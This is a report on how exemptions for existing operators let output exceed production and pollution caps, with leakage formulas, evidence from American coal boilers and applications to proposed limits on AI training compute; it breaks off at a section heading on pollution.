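# Exempting Existing Operators from Production and Compute Caps: Overshoot, Compliance and Leakage

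## What the exemption is and what counts as exceeding a cap

A cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on output, capacity, the use of a resource or the size of an activity. Governments and producer groups have capped oil production, fishing, groundwater pumping and pollution. Many caps include a clause, commonly called grandfathering, that exempts operators active before a cut-off date from the cap or from some stricter rule. The clause splits an industry into an exempt group and a capped group.

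Whoever sets a cap that exempts existing operators has to guess how much those operators will produce or use. If the guess is too low, the total can exceed the intended limit even if everyone follows the rules. How often this happens, and by how much, is an empirical question. It now matters for AI policy too, because several proposals would limit the computing power developers may use to train AI systems, and millions of AI chips already exist.

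### Free permits, later deadlines and stricter standards

*Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011), a survey of American environmental law, sorts the favours that lawmakers grant to existing businesses into relief in time and relief in money. A full exemption is the extreme form of relief in time, because it is complete and has no end date. For example, when Congress made part of the Sabinoso region of New Mexico a wilderness area, it let established grazing continue, which benefited twelve permit holders with up to 1,700 cattle a year. Similarly, the owner of an old lawnmower may run it for as long as it works, whatever emissions standard new mowers have to meet.

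Free allocation resembles an exemption but works differently. The EU's carbon market caps the total emissions of power stations, factories and airlines, which trade permits among themselves (European Commission, 2017). Some factories get part of their permits free, a practice the EU is gradually reducing, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). A factory that emits more than its free permits cover has to buy the rest from somebody else, so all its emissions count towards the total, which stays capped.

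Free permits do not necessarily change how a plant runs. Under the American sulphur dioxide market, regulators calculated each old power plant's free permits from the fuel it burned in 1985–87, and owners kept receiving them after a plant closed. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, conclude that the free permits probably affected neither operations nor retirements. The link to output is closer in the EU, which has adjusted free permits to production levels since 2021. Writers on regulation often use "grandfathering" for both free permits and exemptions from a cap, but a finding that free permits did no harm to a cap is very little evidence about the effect of an exemption.

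A later compliance date is also less than an exemption, though Huber calls it "partial grandfathering". American rules on underground storage tanks treated tanks that came into use after 8 May 1986 as new. Owners of older tanks had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, and after that faced fines of up to $11,000 a day. Everyone ends up under the same rule if the date holds and is enforced, but Huber cites a 2001 government audit that found over a quarter of tanks out of compliance. Some laws require compliance after a triggering event instead of a date, typically a major modification of the plant. This is closer to a true exemption because the owner can often avoid the trigger.

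Other rules set a stricter standard for new plants. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, treats these as part of a wider family of rules that depend on a unit's date of entry. Old plants may face a laxer standard or none at all. Such standards often limit a rate, such as pounds of pollutant per unit of fuel, which does not cap how much a plant produces. Much of the best statistical work concerns rules of this type, above all the US Clean Air Act, so applying the findings to a cap on quantity takes an extra step of reasoning.

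A moratorium stops new entrants or permits but usually sets no cap on operators approved before the cut-off date, so in practice it exempts them.

### Why legislators grant exemptions

The economic case for the exemption rests on sunk investment. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2007) gives the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, in line with the rules at the time. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should install it, but the owner of the old factory would have to pay the full price of the new scrubber plus the cost of removing the old one, and society would gain only the difference in pollution between the two. If the cost exceeds the value of that difference, the rule should exempt the old factory.

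Shavell restricts this argument to durable investments. It does not cover effort that an operator can change from one period to the next, such as how often to inspect a tank for leaks. This matters for caps on output because, although a plant is durable, its owner can mostly decide afresh each year how many hours to run it. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports exempting an old plant from a retrofit, but gives much less support to letting it run as much as its owner likes. Stavins has a different reservation, that the argument about saving on retrofits takes a short-term view and ignores the incentive to keep old equipment going.

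The most common argument for exempting existing operators is that it is unfair for the state to change the rules in the middle of the game. Huber replies that nobody can say where reliance on the old rules begins. If a firm that built a factory deserves protection, a firm that had drawn up plans for one might too, and so might its investors. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that fairness cannot justify exemptions that lack significant limits.

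Legal risk seems to be a weaker reason for exempting existing operators than its prominence suggests, at least in the United States. Owners can claim that a new rule has in effect taken their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Huber cites one sample of such claims in which owners won 9.8% of the time. He thinks the argument carries far more weight in legislatures than in courts.

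Huber and Stavins both think politics explains much of why existing firms are exempted. Existing firms can organise against a rule, unlike firms that do not exist yet. An exemption gives them a reason to drop their opposition and can even win their support because, as Stavins points out, a costly rule for newcomers protects incumbents from competition. In *Grandfathering Coal*, a published panel discussion, Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues (2016) debated how necessary this bargain was in the American case. William Bumpers, a lawyer with coal plants among his clients, said that immediate controls on every major source would have been politically impossible in 1970. Jack Lienke answered that Congress imposed controls on existing sources of water pollution only a couple of years later.

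### Three benchmarks for overshoot

Overshoot is the amount by which output exceeds a stated benchmark. Three benchmarks are in common use. The first is the overall ceiling, the total that the cap was supposed to secure. The second is the output the drafters assumed for the exempt group in their calculations. The third is the output expected from that group without the exemption.

Suppose a government wants to hold an industry to 100 units a year. It caps one group of operators at 60 and exempts the rest, which it expects to account for 40. The capped group cuts to 57, 3 units below its cap, but the exempt group grows to 50, 10 more than expected. The total is 107, which is 7 units above the ceiling even though the capped group did more than the law required. To hold the total at 100, the capped group would have had to cut to 50.

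The benchmarks can give different results, even on whether there was any overshoot. The table shows the example above and three variants, all with invented figures and the same plan of 60 plus 40. The fourth column shows what the exempt group would have produced if the cap had applied to it too.

| Case | Capped group | Exempt group | Exempt group if bound | Total against ceiling of 100 | Exempt group against assumed 40 | Exempt group against "if bound" |
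|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt group expands | 57 | 50 | 40 | +7 | +10 | +10 |
| Capped group's cuts hide the growth | 55 | 42 | 35 | −3 | +2 | +7 |
| Drafters assumed too much | 60 | 38 | 30 | −2 | −2 | +8 |
| Capped group breaks the rule | 68 | 40 | 40 | +8 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, an official report would record success on both of the measures that anyone can check, although the exemption added 8 units to the total. In the last case, the total exceeds the ceiling for reasons unrelated to the exemption. Only a comparison with what would have happened without the exemption isolates its effect, and researchers have to estimate that figure because nobody can observe it.

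They also have to decide what would have happened without the exemption. The table is based on a cap that binds everyone. But if the cap needed the incumbents' consent, and they consented only because they were exempt, then without the exemption there would have been no cap. Suppose the two groups would then have produced 75 and 45 units, or 120 in total. The actual total of 107 is 13 lower. The exempt group still produces 5 units more than it would have without a cap, because it picked up part of the 18 units that the capped group gave up. Economists call this offset leakage. A critic and a defender of the exemption can therefore agree on all the facts but compare them with different alternatives.

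According to Bialek and colleagues, the lawmakers who exempted old coal plant boilers in 1977 expected them to close after an ordinary working life of around 30 years, but many ran for much longer. Finding out whether the exemption was the reason would require comparing them with similar boilers that had no exemption.

### What "existing" would mean in a limit on AI training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP per second measures how fast a machine performs them. Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets one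 H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second.

Their draft sets a per-run training limit, which prohibits any single training run above 10^24 FLOP, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. At its rated speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours (real runs take longer, since chips do not sustain their rated speed). Other proposals set much higher limits. An example in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses 10^27 FLOP.

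A per-run limit restricts the size of each training run but not the number of runs, so there is no total of 100 for the industry to exceed. The ceiling benchmark becomes the limit itself, and the natural measure of overshoot is the largest exempt run. If one exempt developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP under a limit of 10^24, it exceeds the limit a hundredfold, and restraint by other developers does not reduce that overshoot. A limit on the total stock of chips, or on all training in a year, would work more like the example with 60 and 40.

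An exemption for "existing" AI compute could apply to the chip, the site, the operator, the model already trained, or the training run in progress. No training limit with such a clause exists, so any account of what each version would permit is an inference.

An exemption for chips made before the cut-off date would cover a large but finite stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. No new chip could legitimately qualify for the exemption, though an owner might try relabelling (passing off new or capped output as exempt). Owners can still move old chips and wire them together into larger clusters than any that existed on the cut-off date.

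If the exemption belonged to the site, the stock of chips would no longer limit exempt compute, because a data centre's owner can replace the machines inside. Unless the clause also froze the hardware, an exempt site could become several times faster without losing its status. Drafters might end the exemption after a major upgrade, but that would reopen the dispute over what counts as a modification.

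An exemption for operators is looser still. An exempt company could order new chips, build new sites and perhaps buy capped competitors. Huber writes that the producers of existing chemicals are quite likely to produce new ones too, and the same is presumably true of AI developers.

A compute cap needs a rule for counting the training of models that predate it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is already above their limit of 10^24 for new runs. Their draft classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and allows only 10^23 FLOP for it. *Keep the Future Human* adds the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original model, so an old model already above the limit could not be trained further. If a legacy clause excluded the original compute, the model's count would restart at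 zero even though it kept all its abilities.

Whether a cap applies to a training run already in progress depends on its wording. In the example in *Keep the Future Human*, the US government asks companies to stop any "new" training runs that might exceed the limit, which on its face would not cover a run begun the day before. Scher and colleagues would have governments halt any run they discover above the limit and let it resume only with approval. Without an end date or maximum size, an exemption for current runs would let a developer who knew the cut-off date in advance start a very large run just before it and continue afterwards, even though this exemption sounds like the most modest of the five because every run ends eventually.

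The evidence comes from economic theory; statistical studies of exempted power plants and forest concessions; records of caps on oil, water, fishing and computing; legal and treaty texts; and calculations and research on verification. None of it comes from a training limit with an exemption, so any estimate of how operators would use legacy AI compute under one is inferred from other industries and from arithmetic.

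## Economic theory: why exempt operators expand

Economic theory gives seven reasons to expect exempt operators to produce more than the drafters of a cap assumed. Operators can build before the cut-off date, keep old plant going for longer, run it harder and upgrade it in place. They can also respond to the higher prices that the cap causes, pass off capped output as exempt, and lobby to keep the exemption. Several can happen at once, but each requires different conditions and appears differently in the data.

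Economists worked out most of this theory for American pollution rules that are stricter for new plants and cars than for old ones. Those rules raise the cost of new equipment, whereas a cap limits how much the capped group may produce. Most of the reasoning also applies to caps, with a few adjustments.

### Building before the cut-off date

If an exemption covers whatever exists on a certain date, anyone who builds before that date gets it. An operator that planned to build in three years has a reason to build now, because exempt plant will be worth more once the cap binds everyone else. *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, an essay by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke in The Regulatory Review, argues more generally that insulating investors from changes in the law may lead them to overinvest in harmful activities that the law does not yet regulate much. On that view, the effect does not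 require an announced date, only that investors have noticed that lawmakers usually exempt existing operators.

Operators can rush to beat a date only if they see it coming and can build or order before it arrives, so legislators can prevent the rush by choosing a date that has already passed. The American sulphur dioxide market, for example, based its free permits on the fuel burned in 1985–87, which owners could no longer change by 1990.

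Expansion in response to the rule should show up as a jump in orders, permit applications or construction starts between the announcement and the date. A jump could also be ordinary growth, so it is stronger evidence if similar projects unaffected by the rule show no jump.

### Longer life for old plant

Stricter rules for new plants tend to keep old plants running longer and harder, an effect economists call new-source bias. Stavins explains the longer life with a simple model of replacement. A machine brings in the same net revenue every year, but its maintenance costs rise as it ages, and the owner scraps it when a year's maintenance would cost more than that revenue. Competitors keep adding new machines until a machine's lifetime earnings just cover its purchase price.

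In a hypothetical example of the model, maintenance costs nothing at first and rises by $1 a year, and there is no interest. If a new machine costs $50, net revenue settles at $10 a year and owners scrap their machines after 10 years. A rule then adds $22 to the cost of new machines but exempts old ones. Nobody will buy a new machine at the old revenue, so output becomes scarcer and its price rises until net revenue reaches $12 a year, enough for a $72 machine to pay for itself. An old machine is now worth keeping for 12 years, and its owner earns an extra $2 a year without paying anything towards the rule.

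Exempt operators can expand even when the price of output does not rise. Revesz and Lienke consider a utility with one ageing power plant. It should replace the plant when a new one would save more in running costs over its life than it costs to build. A rule that applies only to new plants raises the building cost and, because pollution equipment costs money to run, reduces the savings, so the utility keeps the old plant longer. In the American coal industry, new plants faced a much heavier burden than existing ones. Bialek and colleagues cite official estimates that a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from flue gas, cost $25–150 million for a 100-megawatt boiler. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014.

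The bias is worst for equipment that is slow to wear out and become obsolete. Stavins gives power plants and buildings as examples. Owners can add to the effect by spending more on maintenance throughout a machine's life, which his simple model leaves out.

Under a cap on output, longer plant life can cause overshoot even if no exempt operator expands. If the drafters expected exempt plants to close but they stay open, output will exceed the assumed level. Revesz and Lienke report that by 2012 more than three-quarters of American coal capacity had outlived the 30 years that lawmakers expected, and close to a fifth was more than 50 years old. Age alone is weak evidence that the exemption kept plants open, since the original estimate may have been too low. A better sign is that retirements fall most where the rule adds most to the cost of a replacement.

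A pollution rule can even backfire if it extends the life of old equipment. In a theoretical model from the early 1980s, summarised by Stavins, the economist Howard Gruenspecht showed that a stricter standard for new equipment can temporarily increase total pollution if new equipment is cleaner even without the standard and the standard delays its adoption. Huber makes the same point about over-generous relief for existing operators, which in extreme cases could lead to more pollution than leaving the rule unchanged.

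Gruenspecht applied his model to American cars. A stricter standard raises the price of new cars, so some buyers turn to used ones, whose price then rises too. Owners scrap a car when its value in working order, less its scrap value, is below the cost of repair, so higher used-car prices make cars worth repairing for longer. Using estimates of how strongly buyers and owners respond to prices, he calculated that the 1981 standards cut new-car sales by 2–5% over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than without the new standards and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides fell from the start. Six years after the standards took effect, all three were lower. These are calculations from a model, but they show how soon the effect can reverse when equipment is replaced quickly.

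*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) found that exempting existing plants can slow their replacement without the perverse result of higher total emissions. The paper models exempt status as something an owner loses on scrapping a plant, and fits the model to American power plants from 1985 to 1995. In its simulations, stricter standards for new plants reduced investment in new boilers, as the theory predicts. But emissions did not rise, because the standards mainly discouraged new coal boilers, which are dirtier than oil or gas ones.

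### Heavier use of exempt plant

A company with several plants normally runs the cheapest ones first. If a rule makes new plants more expensive to run, old exempt plants move up the order. American coal plants built after 1977 had to operate scrubbers, which need chemicals and upkeep and use some of the plant's energy, so many older plants became cheaper to run than newer ones. *New Source Review Under the Clean Air Act*, an article by Gruenspecht and Stavins in the magazine Resources, describes utilities cutting output from their new plants and running old ones at full capacity in off-peak seasons and hours. Stavins cites a 1993 statistical analysis by Stanton that confirmed this, and Bialek and colleagues later estimated how many extra hours the exempt plants ran.

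An exempt plant will run more only if it has spare capacity and the rule raises running costs at the plants it covers. A one-off charge for building a new plant would delay construction but would not change how much the owner used the plant afterwards. The extra hours should come when demand is low, because every plant is already running at peak times.

A quantity cap has a more direct effect. Once it binds, a company with both capped and exempt plants can move work to the exempt ones, even if both cost the same to run. The company does not need to build anything or wait for prices to change, so this is probably the fastest of the seven mechanisms.

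### Upgrading in place

Nash and Revesz point out that owners have even more reason to keep an old plant running if they can modernise it without meeting the standard for new ones. The plant keeps its exemption while the owner replaces the parts that limit its output. This is possible only if the exemption belongs to the plant or site and "new plant" is loosely defined. The signs are heavy capital spending on exempt plants, often just below the threshold that would end the exemption, and capacity above its level on the cut-off date.

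American law tried to prevent this by applying the new-plant standard to any old plant that underwent a major modification. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) treats the resulting problem as a separate distortion, in which owners avoid useful repairs and improvements to keep their exemption. In 2000 the utility Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a newer, more fuel-efficient design. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled this a major modification. To go ahead without fitting the new controls, the company agreed to keep the plant's output at its previous level. Critics complained that such conditions discourage good projects. That may be true, but such a limit does allow an old plant to improve without increasing its output.

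The choice of threshold makes a large difference. Gruenspecht and Stavins suggested an explicit limit on maintenance spending of, for example, 3–5% of a plant's value. In 2003 the EPA issued a rule that would have treated work as routine maintenance if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in one year. At that rate, an owner could have spent the plant's full capital cost within five years, and the plant would still have counted as an existing source.

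### Higher prices and the leakage formula

Exempt operators may also expand because of higher prices, regardless of the age of their plant. A cap that works makes the product scarcer, which raises its price and gives exempt operators a reason to produce more. An oil exporter exempt from its OPEC quota is in this position. The result is leakage, the share of the capped group's reduction that is offset by increases elsewhere.

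For one market, the size of leakage depends on three numbers:

- *s* is the exempt group's share of total output before the cap.
- *e* is the exempt group's supply elasticity, the percentage by which it raises output when the price rises by 1%.
- *d* is the demand elasticity as a positive number, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

Let *Q* be total output before the cap, and suppose the cap removes *X* units from the capped group. Let the price rise by a fraction *p*. The exempt group then produces *s·e·p·Q* more units, and buyers purchase *d·p·Q* fewer. The price stops rising when these two responses together account for the units that the cap removed:

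X = s·e·p·Q + d·p·Q

Leakage is the exempt group's increase divided by *X*. Both *p* and *Q* cancel, which leaves:

leakage = s·e / (s·e + d)

Suppose the exempt group produces 40 of 100 units, so *s* = 0.4, and let *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.5. Leakage is then 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. If the cap removes 9 units, the price rises by 10%. Buyers cut their purchases by 5%, from 100 to 95, and the exempt group raises its output by 10%, from 40 to 44, which replaces 4 of the 9 units removed.

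If exempt supply cannot grow, *e* = 0 and leakage is zero. Total output falls by the full 9 units, and the price has to rise by 18% instead of 10% for buyers to reduce their purchases by that much. The exempt group still gains, because it sells the same 40 units at a higher price.

The next table changes one number at a time from the worked example.

| Case | s | e | d | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
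| Worked example | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 44% |
| Exempt supply cannot grow | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Exempt supply responds twice as strongly | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Small exempt group | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Large exempt group | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Buyers respond twice as strongly | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 29% |
| Buyers ignore the price | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive a similar result for oil that somebody pays to leave in the ground. They assume little more than that higher prices lead suppliers to produce more and buyers to purchase less. They find that leakage can reach 100% only if buyers do not respond to price or if other suppliers could expand indefinitely at a constant cost, and they consider both conditions implausible for oil. In their model, the owner of the closed wells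 can pump more from other wells. A capped group producing at its limit cannot increase its output, so only the exempt group's supply appears in the formula above.

The formula strictly applies only to small changes, and its result depends on how long the exempt group has had to respond. In the first few months *e* may be close to zero, because operators can only use the capacity they have, but it rises as they build more. An exemption that covers only existing plant limits how far *e* can rise, while an exemption for operators does not.

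The elasticities are also hard to measure. Forest economists use a related formula, from Murray and colleagues, to estimate how much logging moves elsewhere when a landowner stops cutting. It adds terms for how easily one forest's timber can replace another's and for the carbon each forest holds. If the timber is interchangeable and the carbon is equal, it matches the formula above, provided the size of the restriction is defined as withdrawn harvest divided by remaining harvest. (Some descriptions define it as a share of total supply, which gives nearly the same answer only for small restrictions.) *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design* (Filewod and McCarney, 2023) applied Murray's formula to a conservation project in British Columbia and estimated leakage of about 69%, while the project itself had recently deducted about 11%. Changing the two elasticities by 25% gave estimates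 from 58% to 78%, and published values of those elasticities for the region differ by up to a factor of a hundred.

Leakage compares the exempt group's output with what it would have been without any cap. In the previous section's example of a cap that needed the incumbents' consent, the capped group gave up 18 units and the exempt group added 5, so leakage was 28%. Leakage does not necessarily make the total overshoot the ceiling, because drafters who foresee it can set the capped group's limit lower.

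When price drives expansion, exempt output rises after the price does, and it rises most where operators have spare capacity. Exempt operators with no capped plant of their own also expand, which helps to distinguish this response from a company moving work between its own plants.

### Relabelling

Firms can profit from relabelling capped output as exempt when exempt output is worth more and buyers or inspectors cannot easily tell the two apart. American price controls in the 1970s treated "old" and "new" oil differently, although the two were much alike. Gruenspecht and Stavins write that the policy created perverse incentives and "spawned innumerable lawsuits" before the government replaced it.

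An operator can also relabel an activity. In 1999 the US government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, alleging that they had passed off major overhauls of old plants as routine maintenance. According to Bushnell and Wolfram, some of the work went back 15–20 years. The companies replied that the government had radically redefined what counted as maintenance. The dispute suggests that relabelling can be hard to distinguish from an honest reading of a vague rule.

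The clearest sign of relabelling is that exempt plants report more output than they could physically produce, or more than their use of fuel and other inputs can explain. Without comparing reported output with capacity and inputs, relabelled output is easily mistaken for leakage, because in both cases official figures would show the capped group complying and the exempt group growing.

### Pressure to extend the exemption

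Revesz and Lienke argue that an exemption does not buy off its beneficiaries permanently. Old plants benefit from it every year, so their lobbyists stay on and "work to preserve and enhance their legally created advantage". The lobbyists also have extra profits to defend. According to Stavins, a rule that restricts output can raise the profits of firms already in an industry, but only while something keeps newcomers out.

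In the worked example with *e* = 1, the exempt group's revenue rises by 21%, because its output grows from 40 to 44 units and the price rises by 10%. With *e* = 0, its revenue rises by 18% although its output does not change, so incumbents have a stake in keeping the exemption even when leakage is zero. A tighter cap raises the price further and makes the exemption more valuable, so lobbying is likely to intensify just when the cap begins to have a serious effect.

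Pressure of this kind can succeed only if somebody has the power to change the terms, such as a legislature that must renew the exemption or an agency that decides what counts as a modification. Its signs are postponed end dates, looser thresholds and wider definitions. For example, Nash and Revesz describe how, from 2002, the Bush administration significantly expanded the scope of the American exemption. Looser terms do not prove lobbying, because officials may have other reasons. The administration argued that its changes would benefit the environment by encouraging modernisation. Nash and Revesz accept that the policy encouraged some desirable modernisation but argue that it also discouraged some.

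### When exempt operators do not expand

The same theory predicts little or no overshoot in several situations, such as when exempt plants already run at full capacity and their owners cannot expand them. Neither a higher price nor lower running costs can then increase output. Both conditions must hold, because a plant at full capacity today may have a larger turbine in three years. It may also stay open longer than the drafters expected.

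Exemptions cause problems for less time when equipment wears out quickly, as the example of American cars suggests. An exemption limited to equipment that lasts five years will mostly expire by itself. Rapid technical progress has a similar effect on output if old equipment soon becomes too expensive to run compared with new. For pollution, though, Stavins warns that progress can make the exemption more harmful while it lasts, because each old machine kept in service takes the place of a much cleaner one. AI chips probably wear out and become obsolete faster than power plants, so owners keeping them longer may matter less than owners using them more heavily.

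A second rule can also hold exempt operators back. Bialek and colleagues found less new-source bias in states with strict sulphur rules of their own. Bushnell and Wolfram expected the bias to shrink after the sulphur dioxide market opened in the 1990s, because every plant in it, old or new, then faced the same price for another tonne of pollution. The second rule makes no difference if its limit is so generous that no exempt operator would have reached it.

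Fear of later regulation may restrain operators too. Bialek and colleagues note that exempt plants are especially exposed to any future rule that doesn't exempt them, because they may find it very hard to comply. An owner who expects such a rule in five years is unlikely to pay for an overhaul that takes twenty years to pay for itself, but might run the plant harder in the meantime. Fear of regulation should therefore reduce long-term investment fairly reliably, but it could raise or lower current output.

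Finally, an exemption cannot save plants that are unprofitable for other reasons. At an event covered by the journalist Abby Harvey, the lawyer William Bumpers estimated that 100 gigawatts of American coal capacity would retire by 2025. Harvey mentions cheap natural gas as one possible cause, along with newer rules that did cover existing plants.

### The case for exemptions

The economic argument for an exemption is strongest where compliance would cost an existing operator much more than a newcomer. An old plant may need a retrofit that its designers never planned for, and the previous section described Shavell's argument that this can cost more than it is worth. Revesz and Lienke accept this argument in the short term. They reply that the advantage shrinks as old equipment needs more maintenance and pollution controls become more cost-effective, so it cannot justify an exemption without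 an end date.

Defenders also argue that exemptions protect future investment, which Hsu (2006) gives as part of the rationale for the American exemption of 1977. If a government suddenly changes the rules for plants that people have already paid for, investors will expect it to do so again and will be less willing to build. This is a reasonable concern in industries where plants take decades to pay for themselves. But Revesz and Lienke observe that society does not protect investors from falling demand or new technology, and they see no reason to treat a change in the law differently. Investors can also often foresee legal changes.

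When neither side will compromise, the strongest argument for an exemption is that a cap without one may never be adopted. An imperfect cap is usually better than none. In the worked example, 44% leakage still leaves a net reduction equal to 56% of the capped group's cut, and the formula gives some net reduction whenever buyers respond to the price at all. Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations of oil production closures, varying the elasticities and the pollution from different oil fields, and found a net cut in emissions in nearly 99% of them. On this view, the relevant comparison for a cap with an exemption is no cap, because a perfect cap was never available.

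This argument depends on leakage being the main problem. The formula leaves out plants built to beat the cut-off date, relabelled output and exemptions that grow over time, which together could in principle cancel the whole reduction. The political claim is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how legislators would have voted on a law that was never proposed. Revesz and Lienke cite the American Clean Water Act of 1972, which gave existing sources five years to meet a fairly lax standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as that for new sources. They do not think Congress should have immediately imposed the new-plant standard for air pollution on old plants in 1970, and they would have accepted a full exemption for power plants until they were 30 years old.

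Governments can also win incumbents over by putting them under the cap and giving them free permits. Gruenspecht and Stavins argue that once a cap covers everyone and permits are tradable, old and new plants face the right incentives however the government first allocates the permits. An incumbent can then expand only if another operator uses less of the cap.

Free permits may even be worth more to incumbents than an exemption. In the worked example, with a starting price of $1 a unit, the exemption cuts total output to 95 units, raises the price by 10% and increases the exempt group's profit by about $4.20. If the government instead issues 91 free permits, 40 to the incumbents and 51 to everyone else, total output falls to 91 units and the price rises by about 18%. The incumbents sell the same 40 units as before the policy and earn about $7.20 more. They gain more than under the exemption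 because the cap no longer leaks, which raises the price further at buyers' expense.

Incumbents may still prefer the exemption. Permits for present output would not cover the growth of a company that expects to double in size, and governments can reduce free permits later, as the EU is doing. Free permits also give owners a reason to keep a plant open if closing it means losing them, and to produce more if the allocation increases with output. The American sulphur dioxide permits avoided both problems because owners kept a fixed allocation even after closure.

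Free allocation also requires a total to divide and a way to measure every operator's output, including output from old plants. It could therefore work for a yearly or stock-based limit on AI compute, but not directly for a per-run limit.

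## Statistical studies of exempted power plants and forest concessions

Economists have tested two of these mechanisms, longer life and heavier use, most thoroughly on American coal boilers. Federal law exempted boilers built before a certain date and regulated newer ones, and detailed records cover both groups over decades. The law set a standard for new boilers but did not cap the industry's output or total pollution. These studies can therefore show how exempt plants behave when new plants face higher costs, but not whether exempt plants pushed a total over its limit.

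### New Source Review and its modification rule

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited large new boilers to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from coal. Owners could comply by buying low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permitting process that also required new utility boilers above 73 megawatts to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their fuel would otherwise have released. In practice, this meant installing a scrubber. According to Bialek and colleagues, utility boilers were exempt if construction began before 18 September 1978. Regulators extended the rule to large industrial boilers in 1984 and to small ones in 1989.

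Exempt boilers still had to meet state pollution limits, and those built after 1971 also had to meet the 1.2-pound standard. State limits were usually laxer than those under New Source Review, but they varied widely. This variation later helped researchers separate the effect of the exemption from the effects of other rules.

In 1988 the EPA ruled that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several old coal units was a major modification, which would end their exemption. A court upheld the decision in 1990. Bushnell and Wolfram describe a 1992 rule that allowed projects that improved efficiency even if emissions rose afterwards, provided the rise came from the better efficiency or growing demand. An owner could therefore improve an old boiler and run it for more hours to meet growing demand without losing the exemption.

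The EPA did little to enforce the modification rule until the late 1990s. In 1999 it filed lawsuits demanding new pollution controls or immediate closure, plus penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. Bialek and colleagues cite a count of 275 boilers that came under investigation between 1999 and 2015 and lost their exemption in settlements.

### How much longer exempt boilers ran

Over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. Some owners spent heavily to keep them open. Bialek and colleagues cite a court case in which a Duke Energy representative admitted that some of the company's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit.

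To find out whether the exemption caused such decisions, Bialek and colleagues assembled records of 1,238 coal boilers at 429 power plants from 1985 to 2017, during which 542 boilers retired. Hourly data on operation and emissions began in 1995. No complete official list of exempt boilers existed, so they worked out each boiler's status from its dates and, when that was unclear, asked state agencies or the plants when construction had begun. They also compiled state sulphur rules back to 1970, leaving out California, Maine, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where matching rules to plants was too hard.

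The two groups were very different:

| Average | Exempt boilers | Regulated boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of boilers | 1,030 | 192 |
| Year of entry into service | 1963 | 1993 |
| Age when observed | 37 years | 12 years |
| Capacity | 251 megawatts | 497 megawatts |
| Hours of operation a year | 6,072 | 7,104 |
| Share that retired | 51% | 14% |
| Sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units | 1.03 pounds | 0.35 pounds |

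In these raw figures, exempt boilers ran less and retired more often, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But they were also much older and smaller, and old, small boilers tend to run less regardless of the law. The study's main result therefore depends on estimating how a boiler of the same age and size would have behaved without the exemption.

The study used regressions that adjusted for boiler age and size, state rules, local air quality, fuel prices, growth in electricity demand, and the price of pollution permits. The regressions also accounted for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes in each year. The preferred estimates use boilers owned by private utilities and by commercial or industrial firms, because the status of those boilers was clearest.

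After these adjustments, exempt boilers ran about 787 hours a year more than they would have under New Source Review, an increase of roughly 15%. Their chance of staying in operation another year was 1.5 percentage points higher. They also emitted 2.05 pounds more sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for every hour they ran.

The increase in hours was largest at small boilers. For the smallest, in counties that met air-quality standards and without other sulphur limits, it exceeded 2,500 hours a year. Large boilers already ran most of the time and had little room to increase, which fits the theory that only a plant with spare capacity can respond. Under that theory, exempt boilers should run longer mainly when demand is low, but Bialek and colleagues found about the same effect at every hour of the day.

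The exemption affected boilers' operating hours for about three decades after Congress created it. The effect was fairly stable until around 2010, then became statistically indistinguishable from zero. By then, natural gas had become cheap, and the government had announced new rules that also affected old plants.

In the version published in 2025, Bialek and colleagues revised the estimate to about 1,150 extra hours a year. They also found that the exemption cut a boiler's yearly chance of retirement by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, after 20 years, 72 out of 100 boilers would still be open with the exemption, compared with 44 without it. An exemption can therefore keep many more old plants in service than its drafters expected.

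### How much pollution the exemption added

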